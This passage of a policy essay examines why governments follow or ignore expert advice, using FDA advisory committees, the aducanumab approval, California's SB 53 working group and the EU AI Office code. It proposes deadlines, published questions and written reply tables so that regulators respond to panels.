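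The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else about the existing messages may explain part of the gap. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia, since a change to an existing letter stays in place unless someone removes it, while a new letter needs staff and a budget. This should apply to AI agencies, which have the same habits as other offices. If advisers want the EU AI Office to look at how companies score cheating in tests, they should propose adding a question to the form companies already fill in, rather than creating a new report. SB 53 fits this pattern, though one law isn't enough to confirm it.

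Regulators appear to follow advice much more often when they have asked a panel about a specific product. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of its drug committees' votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97% of the drugs and uses that committees supported, but also a third of those they voted against. Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found more disagreement between 2008 and 2015, when the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations, usually by being stricter. The results may differ partly because a drug that the FDA first refuses and later approves can count as either agreement or disagreement.

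A high follow rate doesn't prove that the committees had much influence, because they and the FDA's staff read the same data. If each independently approved 75% of drugs at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). With good evidence in common, they might agree 88% of the time even if the committees had no influence on the staff.

The FDA's rate is also a poor guide to how often regulators will follow most AI advice. A drug committee answers a narrow question, votes in public, and advises an agency that has to decide. The nearest equivalent in AI is an alert from the EU's Scientific Panel, which the AI Office has to deal with. A general report on AI policy is closer to the cities' trials, since officials can ignore it without anyone noticing.

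### Why advice fails, and what to do about it

Some advice comes too late. The EU's final code appared ten weeks after the Act's deadline and only 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. Companies had seen the drafts, and the Commission couldn't fine them for another year, so the harm was limited. It is worse when an official sends the panel a finished rule and asks for comments within days. The regulator should set the panel's deadline by counting back from the day drafting starts, and ask for an interim version. California's working group published its draft three months before its final report, which gave Wiener time to study its ideas before he added safety rules to SB 53 in July 2025.

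Officials can also ask a question that has only one useful answer, as Congress nearly did when it asked for a plan to build a national AI research resource. A narrower trick is to ask one question and decide another. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee whether the evidence showed that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. On the main question, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The following June the FDA approved the drug by a different legal route, because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease. The FDA had not asked the committee to judge that argument. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, one of Daval's co-authors.

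The FDA may have been entitled to use the other route, but it should have gone back to the committee first. A regulator should publish its question, let the panel propose changes to it, and include "do nothing" among the options. If the legal basis for the decision changes, the panel should get to vote again.

Politicians can use a panel to look busy or avoid blame, but the evidence suggests that Newsom's working group served a different purpose, even though he announced it along with a veto. A panel meant as cover would not usually produce a report so close to the bill he had just rejected. Li had lobbied against the bill Newsom vetoed, yet the group's draft closely echoed its principles, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

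A panel is more likely to serve as political cover if it has no reporting date, if no pending decision depends on its answer, or if the minister can keep its advice secret. The best protection is to give the panel control over publishing its own report. Its members should also be free to correct a minister who misdescribes the report. In 2009 the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt, the chair of the government's drugs council, after he publicly criticised the government for rejecting the council's advice on cannabis. Advisers who can lose their posts for public criticism have reason to keep quiet, so their terms of appointment should protect public disagreement.

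Officials often have no duty to reply to expert advice. They can ignore it without rejecting it or defending a different view, and journalists stop asking after a few months. American transport law has a better rule. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing and must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary is free to refuse but must explain why.

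An AI regulator could reply to each recommendation in a table row that gives the decision, the reason, the evidence and who asked for any change. If California had required a reply within 60 days, the reply would have been due on 16 August 2025, about three weeks before the final amendments. The sponsor could have updated the entry on audits when they were removed from the bill. It might have read: "Rejected because there are too few qualified auditors. Two industry groups requested the change. We will count the auditors again in 2027." Opponents could have disputed the count, and the next legislature would have known what evidence could reopen the question.

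The same table can help with enforcement. For each recommendation the regulator accepts, the row should list the official who will check that companies comply, the record she will ask for, and the date of the first check. For a duty to test models for biological risks, the row might list an evaluator in the AI Office, the raw test logs, and a date within a month of release. Advice isn't ready to become a rule if nobody can fill in all three entries.
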